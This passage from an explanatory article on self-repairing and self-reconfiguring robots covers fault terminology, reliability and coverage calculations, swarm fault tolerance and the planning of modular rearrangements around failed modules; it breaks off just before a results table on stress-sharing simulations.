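# Robots that repair or rearrange themselves: reliability, testing and human oversight

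## What it means for a robot to repair itself

Self-repairing and self-rearranging robots regain some or all of their function after damage without a human repairer. This is called damage recovery, and it covers several different abilities. Some robots learn to walk with a limp. Others drop a failed part and attach a spare, draw power from a neighbouring part, or are made of material that closes over cuts. Engineers have worked on such machines since the 1980s, and the early proposals were for use in space and hostile environments.

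*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) describes experiments with a six-legged robot missing one leg. The robot, a JetHexa with three motors in each leg, normally uses a tripod gait, in which three legs swing while the other three hold the body up, and then the two groups swap. With this gait, the robot fell over without leg 1. Without leg 4, it stayed upright but veered, moving 27 cm forward while turning 64 degrees. Software then generated a gait for the remaining five legs. With the new gait, the robot covered about 67 cm and turned 13 degrees without leg 4, and covered about 70 cm and turned 4 degrees without leg 1.

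This is compensation, because the robot moves differently while its body stays damaged. Although the title includes the word "reconfiguration", only the gait changed. The software first picks a stepping order that keeps at least three feet on the ground. It then adjusts fourteen numbers that set where the feet land and how long and high the steps are. To do this, it simulates thirty candidate gaits at a time over sixty generations. Each candidate gains points for distance forward and loses points for drifting, turning and rocking. The search takes under an hour. It can succeed because a hexapod has redundancy, meaning more legs than it strictly needs to walk.

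A robot built from detachable units could instead change its body. It might shed the stump and attach a spare leg, or move a working leg to the empty corner. Farghdani and Chhabra mention one system in which a second robot replaces a failed one, and another in which neighbouring robots carry a damaged robot to a repair site.

Material healing suits a leg that has torn or cracked, but would do little for one that has come off and been left behind. Farghdani and Chhabra list self-healing polymers and composites that weld under light, and note that rigid robots more often rely on replacement.

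If the leg is intact but its electronics have failed, the robot may need only resource sharing, in which neighbouring units supply the failed one with power, sensing or communication. *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a 2026 experiment there with Mori3, a robot made of four triangular units. The researchers cut off the central unit's battery power, sensing and wireless link, which would normally have blocked the other three units. The neighbouring units supplied what it lacked, and the robot walked up to a barrier and folded itself to pass underneath. The wiring for this can be simple. *3PAC*, a design for modular robots, carries power and local messages through three electrical contacts between units.

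In the strict sense, self-repair means recovery that changes the robot's body by rejoining, replacing or healing parts. A damaged robot that walks with a limp has recovered without repairing itself. The distinction matters for safety testing. Mayoral, Kojcev and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Self-Adaptable Robots* that in conventional robot-building, changing a component or the assembly forces engineers to redo every later step, including programming and testing. By the same reasoning, a test of the intact robot remains valid only for whatever the recovery did not change.

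| Route | What changes | What the earlier test still covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Movement | Undamaged parts, wiring, materials | Balance, speed and loads in the new gait |
| Self-reconfiguration or part replacement | Connections, and usually movement too | Each unit and connector taken singly; nearly everything after an exact like-for-like swap | Reach, strength and stability of a new shape |
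| Material healing | Material | Shape, software and planned movements | Strength of the healed spot, unless the test included healed samples |
| Resource sharing | Power and data flow | Shape and planned movements | Load on the donor units; whether cutting one unit's power still stops it |

The last entry comes directly from the Mori3 experiment. Disconnecting the battery is an ordinary way to make a machine safe to touch, but in that experiment the unit without a working battery kept moving.

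### Faults, failures and time in working order

Damage is physical harm to the body, such as a missing leg. Definitions of *fault* vary. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines it as an unpermitted deviation of some property from its normal condition. The OPC Foundation, adapting a functional-safety standard, similarly defines it as an abnormal condition that may reduce what a unit can do. The 2015 entry *fault* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, is narrower and requires that the item be unable to perform. A leg with a hairline crack that still bears its load has a fault under the first two definitions but not the third. The wider sense is more useful for damage recovery because it lets a robot respond to a fault before it can no longer walk.

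Definitions of failure also differ. Electropedia defines it as the loss of ability to perform as required, whereas IFAC's definition requires a permanent interruption. A walking robot that falls, computes for an hour and then walks on has failed by the first definition, but arguably not by the second.

Anyone reading a reliability figure should ask which meaning it uses. Reliability is the probability that a machine completes a mission without failure. In *Reliability*, a NASA explainer, Adams holds that a reliability statement is complete only when it gives the probability, the intended function, the time and the conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) also defines the term for a stated interval and stated conditions, including maintenance. Calling a walking robot "ninety-five per cent reliable" means little without specifying how far it must walk, on what ground and with what load.

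Availability is the share of time a machine is in working order. IFAC computes it from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If a robot fails on average once in 100 hours of work and a technician needs three days to reach and repair it, its availability is 100/172, or about 58%. If the robot recovers by itself in an hour, its availability is 100/101, or about 99%. *What is Reliability?* (Adams, 2024) includes a conversion table that equates 99% availability with nearly 88 hours out of service a year. The chance of completing a given mission without any failure is the same in both cases. This kind of recovery greatly improves availability, but it improves reliability only if it is quick enough, or the mission tolerant enough, that the interruption does not count as a failure.

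Partial recovery complicates the count further. Under Electropedia's definition of *up state* (2015), an item can be in working order for some functions and out of order for others at the same time. A limping six-legged robot may be able to crawl back to its charger but not to carry a load.

### The recovery loop

However a robot is repaired, somebody or something has to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a response, carry it out and check the result. With an ordinary machine, a technician does all five. Reliability engineers use "coverage" to mean the probability that a system detects, isolates and correctly recovers from a failure, given that one has occurred.

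Technicians find faults by looking and listening, often on scheduled visits, and they notice things no sensor was fitted to detect, such as a smell of burning. A machine compares its sensor measurements with the predictions of a model of the system. IFAC calls an indicator based on the difference a residual. The machine can make this comparison continuously, which helps because, as Electropedia notes, delay in recognising the need for maintenance can lower availability. But it detects a narrower range of faults than a technician does. For example, a robot that monitors only its walking speed will miss a split casing until the split slows it down.

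In IFAC's scheme, diagnosis has two parts: isolation, which determines the kind and location of a fault, and identification, which determines its size and how it changes over time. A technician can open the casing, swap a suspect part and see whether the symptom goes away, but a robot has only its own sensors. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) argues that the usual method, self-diagnosis followed by a plan written in advance, often fails because the diagnosis is wrong or no suitable plan exists. The paper's six-legged robot skips diagnosis. When it detects a drop in performance, it tries gaits from a stored repertoire until one works well enough. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) defends a similar shortcut by comparing the robot to a patient who needs a doctor to find the cause of a pain but can usually predict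 which movement will hurt. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the shortcut's limitation, since a patient who finds a comfortable way to walk on a broken ankle still has the injury and hasn't learned whether it is getting worse.

At the next step, a technician has wide discretion and can take the machine out of service, while software has only the options its designers gave it. Farghdani and Chhabra's planner handles the loss of one leg, or of two if at least two remain on each side, and returns an error for anything worse. That error case is easy to overlook but worth including, because it marks the point at which the robot should stop trying. Designers can also choose a response before any damage occurs. A robot that learns after being damaged may walk badly during its first trials, so *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) proposes a policy (the learned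 rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands) chosen to perform well on average across the possible types of damage. The robot uses this policy even while intact, so it presumably performs somewhat worse then than it would with the policy best suited to an undamaged body.

Technicians normally switch a machine off before repairing it, and they aim to restore a tested design. A robot that recovers on its own has to act while powered, with a damaged body, on whatever ground it is on. Trial movements can damage it further. Farghdani and Chhabra say this is why they searched only in simulation, which made their results less accurate. The real robot travelled less far and turned more than the simulation predicted, which they attribute partly to a simplified model of friction.

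The machine's version of the repair loop looks weakest at the final check. A technician can compare the repaired machine with a specification, but the robot that Cully and colleagues built stops searching when a gait it has tried performs better than 90% of the best performance it still predicts for any gait. That prediction can fall after each trial that goes worse than expected, so the standard is what the damaged body can probably manage, which may not be enough for the job. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell also count it as a failure when service goes wrong because the specification did not adequately describe the function, as it would if a gait met a speed target but tipped the cargo off.

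### By hand, by remote control, or alone

The JetHexa experiment appears only partly autonomous. The software chose the gait, but the method assumes a list of the missing legs, so the robot did not detect or diagnose the damage itself. A motion-tracking system in the laboratory measured how far the robot went because the robot's own motion sensor was too noisy. That measurement would not have been available outside the laboratory.

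The same question matters even more for robots whose bodies change shape. Most of these are made of connected modules, self-contained units that usually have their own motor, battery and processor. A robot's configuration is which modules it has and how they connect. In *Decoding Modular Reconfigurable Robots*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish merely modular robots, whose parts come apart for easier assembly and maintenance, from reconfigurable ones, which can take on different shapes when the connections between modules change. Their definition doesn't specify who changes the connections.

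A person may do the physical work of repairing or rearranging a robot. In the approach that Mayoral and colleagues propose, people add or remove modules and the robot then retrains itself for its task. The researchers tried this with a three-joint arm, trained in simulation for a million iterations. If training fails, the system reports this, and the user redefines the task or adds another module. The learning is automatic, but a person has handled every part before the robot moves and could refuse to switch it on.

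A person may also control the robot from a distance, through teleoperation, making the decisions that the motors carry out. *Memento Mori*, a doctoral thesis on the Mori3 robot, introduces joysticks that users can rearrange to match robots of different shapes, along with software meant to prevent dangerous actions. Such a system lets a robot with a new shape perform a new task without a controller written for that task. Someone watching a video of the robot could easily think it was acting by itself.

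The term *self-reconfiguration* fully applies only when the robot both selects the new configuration and carries it out, without a person handling or steering it. The autonomy may still cover only a single step. A robot can dock two modules unaided after a researcher has decided that they should dock, and a video of the docking will not show who made that decision.

### Where the idea came from

Modular robotics had this ambiguity from the start. Fukuda and Nakagawa (1987), in *A Dynamically Reconfigurable Robotic System (Concept Of A System And Optimal Configurations)*, proposed robots whose units detach and combine on their own to suit the task, and listed self-repair among the advantages. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (1988), in *Self organizing robots based on cell structures*, presented CEBOT, short for cell-structured robot, and wrote that damaged cells "can be repaired or replaced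 automatically". In the experiments they reported, cells only approached each other, connected and separated. According to a Japanese grant record for 1988 in the KAKEN database, light-emitting diodes and light sensors guided one cell towards another, roughly at first and then precisely, and a motor-driven hook joined them. This was a real achievement in docking, which a robot needs in order to replace a broken part, but the robot would also have to find the broken part and decide to replace it.

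Liang and colleagues date CEBOT to 1985, slightly before these papers. *Related Work*, a comparison table from the Japanese national research institute AIST, also lists CEBOT as the first modular robot proposed. It credits the first self-repair experiment to Fractum, a later machine of AIST's own.

The reasons for wanting such machines have changed little. Fukuda and Nakagawa (1990) argued for CEBOT in space, where resources are limited, and the 1988 paper added factories and hostile environments. Modularity is a further reason, because each added module can break and disable part or all of the robot. *Memento Mori* describes the resulting failures as having "the frequency of a distributed system but the severity of a centralised system". A robot of many modules may therefore need some form of recovery to be as dependable as a simpler robot that has none.

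## Reliability calculations for machines that repair themselves

Take a robot made of n modules that stops working if any one of them fails. Each module has a probability r of lasting through the mission. If the failures are independent, meaning that one module's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the robot's reliability is r multiplied by itself n times:

R = r^n

With r = 0.99, ten modules give 0.99^10 = 0.904 and twenty give 0.99^20 = 0.818. Each module fails on one mission in a hundred, but the twenty-module robot fails on almost one in five. For the whole robot to reach 0.99, each of its twenty modules could fail only about once in two thousand missions. In *Memento Mori*, Holdcroft, who introduced the Mori3 robot, makes the general point that adding modules lowers the odds of a mission without failure, however robust each module is.

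### Spare modules

The picture changes if the robot has twelve modules and a task for which any ten suffice. It completes the mission if no module fails, or one, or two, so those three probabilities add up:

- no failures: 0.99^12 = 0.88638
- exactly one failure: 12 × 0.01 × 0.99^11 = 0.10744
- exactly two failures: 66 × 0.01^2 × 0.99^10 = 0.00597

The 12 is the number of modules that could be the one to fail, and the 66 is the number of possible pairs. The total is 0.99979, or about 0.9998. For any robot with n modules of which k must work, the same reasoning gives

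R = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i modules out of n.

Adding two spares to the ten-module robot cuts its chance of failure from 9.6% to 0.02%, or one mission in about 4,900. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the formula assumes that any ten working modules can do the job, wherever the dead ones are. In a real body, position matters. If a module in the middle of a snake robot dies, the robot can't work as a shorter snake until something removes the dead module and closes the gap. The formula also assumes that this repair always succeeds.

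### Majority voting

An older approach does not require finding the failed part. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed 1956), von Neumann treated error as an essential part of how a machine works. He proposed feeding the same information into three identical machines and accepting the majority answer. If each machine errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong only when at least two machines err, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. For example, if each machine errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

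Something has to count the votes, though, and that part can fail too. Von Neumann gave the vote-counting element, which he called a majority organ, an error probability ε of its own. The error after the vote is then

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε = 0.01, the 2.8% becomes 3.7%. Repeated voting limits errors only if ε is below 1/6. At or above that level, the output's error rate approaches 50%, however reliable the machines were at first.

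Von Neumann's rigorous construction, which had to work for any network, required each basic component, which he called an organ, to have an error probability below 0.73%. To keep the final error at 2%, that probability had to be 0.41%. The construction also roughly tripled the number of organs for every extra step in the longest chain of operations, and von Neumann himself called it impractical. He then proposed a scheme that carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and takes the state of nearly all the lines as the signal's value. With enough lines, the chance of a wrong reading can be made as small as the designer likes, but only if errors on different lines are independent. Three lines split from a single line are always right or wrong together, so he had to shuffle the lines between stages to restore their independence.

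Von Neumann's components err independently at each operation, so one that was wrong a moment ago may well be right now, but a broken sensor on a robot usually stays broken. Three voting sensors can tolerate one such loss, but after a second the two broken sensors may outvote the good one. On a long mission, the robot therefore has to identify the failed sensor and ignore its vote, so it still needs a way to detect faults. Von Neumann also observed that a machine whose answer comes out through a single component cannot be more reliable than that component. This applies directly to robots, including those with spares, which depend on final components such as the switch that brings a spare into use.

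### Coverage

Around 1969, engineers working on computers that could replace their own failed parts began to quantify this weakness, using a measure they called coverage. Such computers were useful on spacecraft, where no technician could reach them. *A Methodical Approach to Analyzing and Synthesizing a Self-Repairing Computer* (Dorrough, 1969) is another work on these computers from the same period.

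Suppose the twelve-module robot handles each failure correctly 90% of the time, and any mistake, such as failing to detect a dead module or shutting down the healthy one beside it, ends the mission. Its chance of handling every failure correctly is 0.9 if one module fails and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if two do.

| Modules that fail | Probability | Chance that the robot copes | Contribution to reliability |
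|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88638 | 1 | 0.88638 |
| 1 | 0.10744 | 0.9 | 0.09670 |
| 2 | 0.00597 | 0.81 | 0.00483 |
| 3 or more | 0.00021 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 0.988, down from 0.9998. The chance of failure has risen from 0.00021 to 0.0121, making it about 59 times as high. Nearly nine-tenths of that chance comes from missions on which a single module failed and the robot, which had two spares, didn't use them properly.

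A third spare would slightly lower the reliability, to 0.987, because the thirteenth module is one more that can fail in a way the robot mishandles. The probability of such a failure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per module, so a robot of n modules cannot have a reliability above 0.999^n, however few modules the task requires. Improving the coverage works better than adding modules. With two spares, the robot would have to handle about 99.3% of failures correctly to reduce its chance of failure to one in a thousand.

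The 90% is only an illustration, and a real value is hard to establish because it depends on which faults occur and how often. *Computer systems*, a thesis on predicting reliability, calculates coverage from the frequencies of different errors and includes faults in the recovery hardware itself. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, modelled permanent, intermittent and transient errors separately, along with events that interfere with a recovery already under way. They found that treating an error as temporary and trying to recover from it can make a system less reliable than removing the affected component at once. This could happen in a robot with a loose connector. Each retry restores the contact and appears to succeed, but the faulty connector stays in place and can fail again, perhaps while the robot is crossing a gap.

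### Failures with a shared cause

All of these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Modules of the same robot share weather, software and suppliers, so their failures are often not independent, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose that on one mission in a thousand the robot is submerged and every module floods. The twelve-module robot with perfect coverage then has a reliability of 0.999 × 0.99979 = 0.9988, and its chance of failure is nearly six times what it would be without the flooding. Adding spares can't bring that chance below one in a thousand, because they would flood too.

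A software fault can do the same if every module runs the same program and meets the same situation. Voting does not protect against this, because three copies of one faulty program will give the same wrong answer. A fault confined to the recovery routine is harder to notice because the robot works normally until the first module fails. The robot then cannot respond, so its coverage is effectively zero. All twelve modules must last, which has a probability of 0.99^12 = 0.886. A robot with ten modules and no spares would be more reliable, at 0.904.

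Bad connectors are harder to notice, because the modules need not fail at the same moment. Suppose one robot in twenty gets all its connectors from a bad batch, which gives each of its modules a 10% chance of failing. Modules in the other robots have about a 0.53% chance, so the average across all robots is still 1%. An engineer who tested modules picked at random from the whole production run would measure r = 0.99 and predict the same 0.9998 as before. But a robot from the bad batch has an 11% chance of losing more than two modules. Averaged over all the robots, the chance of failure is about 0.0056, or 27 times the prediction, even though the engineer measured the average module reliability correctly.

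Physical damage also tends to break several things together. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (Sikka, Shen and Mou, 2026) addresses structural damage that can disrupt both a modular spacecraft's mechanical connections and its communications. The robot may then lose a part and the means of organising its replacement in the same accident.

Builders can reduce shared causes of failure by sealing modules separately, buying from several suppliers or writing the recovery software independently of the rest. In modular robots, however, varying the modules can make them less interchangeable. Identical modules can replace one another, but they also share the same weaknesses.

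### Swarms and partly failed robots

A swarm of separate robots seems a much better case for redundancy, since no robot is attached to another. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that the literature often claimed that swarms were robust but less often supported the claim with analysis. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested this claim with ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots.

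The robots had to move as a flock towards an infrared beacon, using only their own sensors. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot blocked it, but not which direction the beacon was in. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and this difference moved the flock towards the beacon, as long as it had at least five robots.

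The flock needs at least five of its ten robots, so the formula for spares applies directly. Bjerknes and Winfield had no systematic failure data for e-pucks, so they used a mean time between failures of eight hours from a two-year record of thirteen other robots. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the probability that a robot still works after t minutes is e^(−t/480). A single robot's reliability stays above 0.99 for less than five minutes. The flock's calculated reliability is 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. At the measured speed of 12.4 cm a minute, the flock travels about 12 metres in 100 minutes.

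This calculation treats a failed robot as absent. In the trials, the researchers induced failures and timed how long the flock took to get clear of the failed robots, with ten runs for each condition. A robot that had failed completely was just an obstacle, and the flock left it behind in 387 seconds on average, compared with an estimated 328 seconds if the failure had not slowed the flock at all. When a robot's motors failed but its sensors and signals still worked, the average rose to 879 seconds, because its neighbours continued to treat it as a member and stayed close to it. With two such robots, the flock reached the beacon in only six runs out of ten, and as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

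Bjerknes and Winfield call this escape "swarm self-repair", although the flock abandons the failed robots and continues with fewer members. They worked out that the flock's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of robots, N, and that its diameter is proportional to the same square root. On average the flock has to travel half its own diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so the escape time is proportional to N. The measured time of 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot.

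Forty robots would therefore need nearly 59 minutes to get away from one anchor. If each robot has a mean time between failures of eight hours, one of the forty fails about every twelve minutes, so between four and five failures would be typical in 59 minutes. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the flock can cope with having up to 10% of its robots out of action at once, or four of the forty. The calculated reliability is about 0.5, compared with roughly 0.97 for ten robots and 0.89 for twenty.

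The figure of 0.5 is pessimistic because it treats every failure as the anchoring kind. The 10% rule comes from trials with ten robots, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not hold for larger swarms. The direction of the result is more certain than the number, because it requires only that a larger swarm takes longer to escape and that failures are more frequent in it.

One possible remedy is to deal with faults before they cause a robot to hold back the rest of the swarm. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues that swarms could do this because many faults develop gradually. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting to faults after they appeared.

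Adding modules can also help when the problem is noise rather than breakdown. *Coherent movement of error-prone individuals through mechanical coupling* describes robots made of up to 49 Kilobots, simple vibrating modules with poor sensing and motion, linked by springs in a square grid. Robots with more modules moved more accurately, because the modules' errors pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out. Speed fell as the grid grew to four by four, then stayed constant at larger sizes. Von Neumann needed something close to this cancellation from his bundles of lines. The errors don't cancel in an anchored flock, because a robot with dead motors always pulls the flock back toward where it stopped.

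### The Mori3 study

In *Scalable robot collective resilience by sharing resources* (*Science Robotics*, February 2026), Holdcroft, Bolotnikova and colleagues claim to have reversed the usual drop in reliability as modules are added to robots whose modules are physically joined. According to EPFL, the study considers modules that each have power, communication and sensing, with every resource equally likely to fail. Reliability still fell as the number of modules grew when they shared only one or two of these resources, but rose when they shared all three.

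A simple model shows why. It is a reconstruction from that verbal description, and the study's own equations may differ. Let each resource in each module work with probability s. An unshared resource has to work in every module, with probability s^n. For a shared resource, suppose that one working copy anywhere can serve the whole robot, so the resource is lost only if all n copies fail. If the modules share m of the three resources, the reliability is

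R = [1 − (1 − s)^n]^m × s^(n(3 − m))

With s = 0.99, this gives:

| Resources shared | 1 module | 4 modules | 10 modules | 20 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.740 | 0.547 |
| One | 0.970 | 0.923 | 0.818 | 0.669 |
| Two | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.904 | 0.818 |
| All three | 0.970 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

Sharing two resources improves reliability at every size, but reliability still falls as modules are added. The remaining resource has to work in every module, so the formula still contains the original r^n term, which eventually dominates. That term disappears only when the modules share every resource.

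Assuming that one battery could run twenty modules is too generous, but reliability still rises with the number of modules under a stricter assumption. If the robot needs three-quarters of the copies of each resource, its reliability is 0.998 with four modules and more than 0.999999 with twenty. A large robot has many spare batteries, and it is very unlikely to lose more than a quarter of them if they fail independently.

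Jamie Paik, who led the research, says that this is the first time anyone has found a way to reverse the trend. The claim concerns sharing all three resources and how this affects reliability as the robot grows; sharing power alone is older. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (2012) compares ways of sharing power in the modular robot REPLICATOR, and notes that without sharing, a module that runs out of energy may be unable even to detach itself from the others. *MoCLORA* describes a climbing robot, ROMERIN, whose modules can power one another if a battery stops working. Paik's laboratory reported in *3PAC* that power sharing extended the running time of a simple modular robot by up to 62%.

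The physical test was much narrower than the claim. One four-module robot walked under a barrier while its central module, cut off from its own power, communication and sensing, relied on its neighbours for all three. Holdcroft describes this as reviving a dead module and bringing it "back to full functionality". It is unclear from EPFL's account whether the robot detected the loss itself, or who decided when it should walk or fold.

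The test is good evidence that one module can run on its neighbours' resources, but it did not measure the trend, which comes from the calculation. To measure the trend, researchers would have to run robots of several sizes until they failed and count the failures. The failure in the test was also limited, because the central module lost its resources but evidently kept the connections through which its neighbours supplied it. A blow that crushed the module could destroy both the battery and the connections, which is the kind of damage that concerns Sikka and colleagues.

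The sharing in the Mori3 test doesn't extend to motors. *Memento Mori* lists four things that each module carries on board: sensing, power, communication and actuation (movement). The modules share only the first three. A neighbour can send current to a motor but can't replace its gearbox. If every motor must work and each has a reliability of 0.99, the reliability of a twenty-module robot is back at 0.818, however well the modules share the rest. The reversal can hold for the whole robot only if it can do its job with some joints stuck, or if its motors fail so rarely that designers can ignore them.

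Faults can also spread through the shared lines. A short circuit in one module could lower the voltage in the others, and a faulty transmitter could fill the common channel with meaningless signals. A bad sensor could mislead modules that would have done better using their own readings. The contacts may also be a common weak point. In *3PAC*, an earlier design that the Mori3 robot may or may not use, power and messages pass through the same three contacts, so dirt or corrosion there might interrupt both.

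Even a small risk that one module's failure will disable the shared lines for every module changes the trend. If each module has a one in a thousand chance of failing this way, the reliability in the bottom row of the table must be multiplied by 0.999^n. The result peaks at 0.998 with two modules, then falls to 0.980 with twenty and 0.905 with a hundred. A twenty-module robot is still far more reliable with sharing (0.980) than without it (0.547). But adding modules beyond two again makes the robot less reliable, for the same reason that extra spares stopped helping the robot with imperfect coverage.

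Designers can fit fuses or switches that cut a faulty module off from the lines. If these catch 99% of the dangerous faults, the reliability of a hundred-module robot recovers to 0.999. The calculation then needs a separate coverage figure for these devices, which have to distinguish a module that is short-circuiting from one that is drawing a lot of current because it needs help.

EPFL suggests extending the method to swarms whose members could dock to exchange energy and information. Bjerknes and Winfield's trials are a reason to be careful about which robots receive that help. A completely dead e-puck barely delayed the flock, while one with power and signals but no working motors held it back for several minutes. Recharging a robot with a flat battery would make it useful to the swarm again, but if its motors have also failed, recharging it could make it delay the swarm more than it did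 when dead.

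## Simulations of modular robots that rearrange around failed parts

Spare modules help a robot only if it can move them to the right place. A planner takes the current configuration, a target configuration and a list of dead modules, and searches for a sequence of moves from the current configuration to the target. The robot must stay in one piece, the modules must not collide, and no step may depend on a dead module to move, supply power or pass on messages.

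### A seven-module example

Much of the theory concerns square modules on a grid. In the model used in *Compacting Squares* (Akitaya, Demaine and colleagues, 2021), a module can move in two ways. It can slide along the sides of two adjacent modules into the next empty cell, or go round the corner of one module if the cell it passes through is empty.

Take a snake of seven modules in which the middle one, X, has died:

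```
Start:   1 2 3 X 5 6 7

End:         1 2 7
             3 X 5 6
```

The failed module, X, still holds the two halves together, but no power or messages pass through it. The working modules can restore the link by building a bridge over X. Module 1 goes round the corner of module 2 and slides along until it sits on top of module 3. Module 7 does the same at the other end and stops on top of module 5. Module 2 then slides up the side of the stack formed by modules 3 and 1, crosses the top of module 1 and drops into the gap above X. After seven moves, all six working modules are connected without X, so its neighbours can release it.

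The order matters because if module 2 had moved first, module 1 would have had nothing to hold on to. *Compacting Squares* calls a module like module 2 a cut square, meaning that the configuration falls into separate pieces without it.

The rule against relying on X adds one move to this plan. If module 1 could slide across the top of X into the gap, module 2 would need only one move to take its place on module 3, and the robot would finish in six moves. A planner therefore needs information on whether a dead module's casing can still bear a load.

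### Why trying every configuration fails

Seven square modules can form 760 different connected shapes on a grid, counting rotated and mirrored copies separately. Twenty can form about 23 billion, and thirty about 19 quadrillion. If one of the thirty modules is dead, it could be in any of the thirty positions in each shape. A computer that checked a million configurations a second would need about 18,000 years to list all these configurations.

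Finding a way to rearrange modules is much easier than finding the one with the fewest moves. *Compacting Squares* cites a 2006 proof that sliding squares can always get from one connected shape to any other, in a number of moves that grows at most with the square of the number of modules. Finding the fewest moves is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as robots get larger. A better algorithm can still save many moves. On one spiral shape, the algorithm in *Compacting Squares* needed 15,441 moves, while an older one needed 92,074.

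These guarantees depend on how the modules move. In *Characterizing Universal Reconfigurability of Modular Pivoting Robots* (2020), Akitaya, Demaine and colleagues note that some shapes made of pivoting squares have no legal move that keeps them connected. In *Self-Reconfiguration Planning for Deformable Quadrilateral Modular Robots* (2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues prove that a valid sequence of moves exists for shapes made of at least seven of their four-sided modules, excluding straight lines. The proofs also assume that every module can move. A dead module can't move itself, so the others must carry it or leave it behind, and a proof for a healthy robot may not hold for a damaged one.

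### Central plans and local rules

In central planning, one computer has a map of the whole robot and decides every move. From the map, it can calculate that any one module in a closed ring of eight could leave without splitting the robot. However, it needs an accurate map and a working link to every module, and damage may make the map wrong and break the links. In the seven-module snake, a computer in the left half would have no wired link to the right half.

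With local rules, each module acts on messages from its neighbours, so the robot has no central computer that could fail. But a module may not be able to determine whether it can safely leave. In the ring of eight, a module's two neighbours would still be connected without it, but only by a path of six steps around the rest of the ring. A module that checks only two steps ahead doesn't find that path, so it stays in place even though it could safely leave.

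### TransforMARS: carrying faulty drones

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TransforMARS*, apply central planning to flying robots made of small four-rotor drones that lock together. A drone whose rotors have failed adds weight but no lift, so it can travel only when attached to enough working drones to carry it.

The planner decides what is enough by calculating a controllability margin. It works out every combination of thrust and turning force that a group of drones can still produce, then measures how far the combination needed for hovering lies from the edge of that range. The margin is positive if hovering lies inside the range and negative if it lies outside, in which case the group cannot fly stably. The planner receives the list of faulty drones as an input and proceeds as follows:

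1. It finds the arrangement of the healthy and faulty drones that has the largest margin, and makes this the target.
2. For each faulty drone, it tries adding one healthy drone, then two, and so on until a group has a positive margin. If suitable drones are not already next to the faulty one, it brings them from elsewhere in the robot, taking into account how far they must fly and how well the rest of the robot can fly without them.
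3. It plots a route for each group and moves any drones that are in the way, preferably to places that the target shape needs filled anyway.
4. The groups carry the faulty drones to their final positions.
5. The remaining healthy drones fill the gaps, in an order that prevents one drone from blocking the path of a later one.

Huang and colleagues tested this in simulation on a few worked cases and gave no success rate. The cases included a six-drone rectangle with two faulty drones, a hollow square with one, and an eleven-drone heart shape. For the heart, sending blocking drones to useful places shortened the plan from eleven steps to eight and the total path from 46 units to 34.

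They compared the method with two earlier planners on a three-by-three square with one faulty drone. It needed 36% fewer steps than a 2020 method that attaches a single healthy drone to each faulty one, and its average margin was up to 78% higher. Compared with the group's own previous planner, it needed about 17% more steps and had a margin about 20% lower. The step percentages would fit plans of seven steps for the new method, eleven for the 2020 method and six for the previous planner, so they describe one example and don't measure how often the new planner succeeds. The new method's main advantage is that, unlike the group's previous planner, it accepts several faulty drones and irregular shapes.

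Nine real drones then flew the planned paths for a triangle with two faulty units. They never docked, so the two drones representing the faulty units presumably flew on their own rotors. Huang and colleagues say that existing docking and separation mechanisms become noticeably unstable after a single use, and that nobody had yet reported a successful real-world reconfiguration of this kind.

*Self-assembling Modular Aerial Robot for Versatile Aerial Tasks* (Sugihara, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes three flying modules that joined in mid-air, bent into new shapes and separated again. In another experiment, two modules docked successfully in all 20 trials using only their own sensors. This is impressive, but 20 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. None of the modules was faulty, so the experiments did not test whether healthy modules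 could carry a failed one.

### Stress-sharing: following a distress signal

Sikka and colleagues model their local rules for modular spacecraft on wound healing. When a module stops sending its regular signal, its neighbours create a distress token that records the direction of the dead module and pass it on. Each module that receives the token corrects the direction for its own position, so no module needs a map or a positioning system. If the dead module is one step east of module A, and A is one step east of module B, then B's token points two steps east.

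A module with a token checks whether it can leave safely. It can if it has only one working neighbour, or if all its working neighbours could still reach one another within two steps without it. It then pivots around a neighbour in the direction that best matches the token. If no available pivot leads towards the damage, it makes a random one. Each module may move at most five times and relay tokens at most fifty times, so the process must end. In an optional second phase, the displaced modules try to retrace their moves and restore the original shape.

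The researchers simulated structures of 10 to 160 modules, ran 500 trials for each combination of conditions, and counted only damage that split the structure. Some structures were branching, with no closed loops, and others were dense, with each module joined to all its neighbours. The table shows results for randomly scattered damage. The first figure in each pair is for branching structures and the second is for dense ones.

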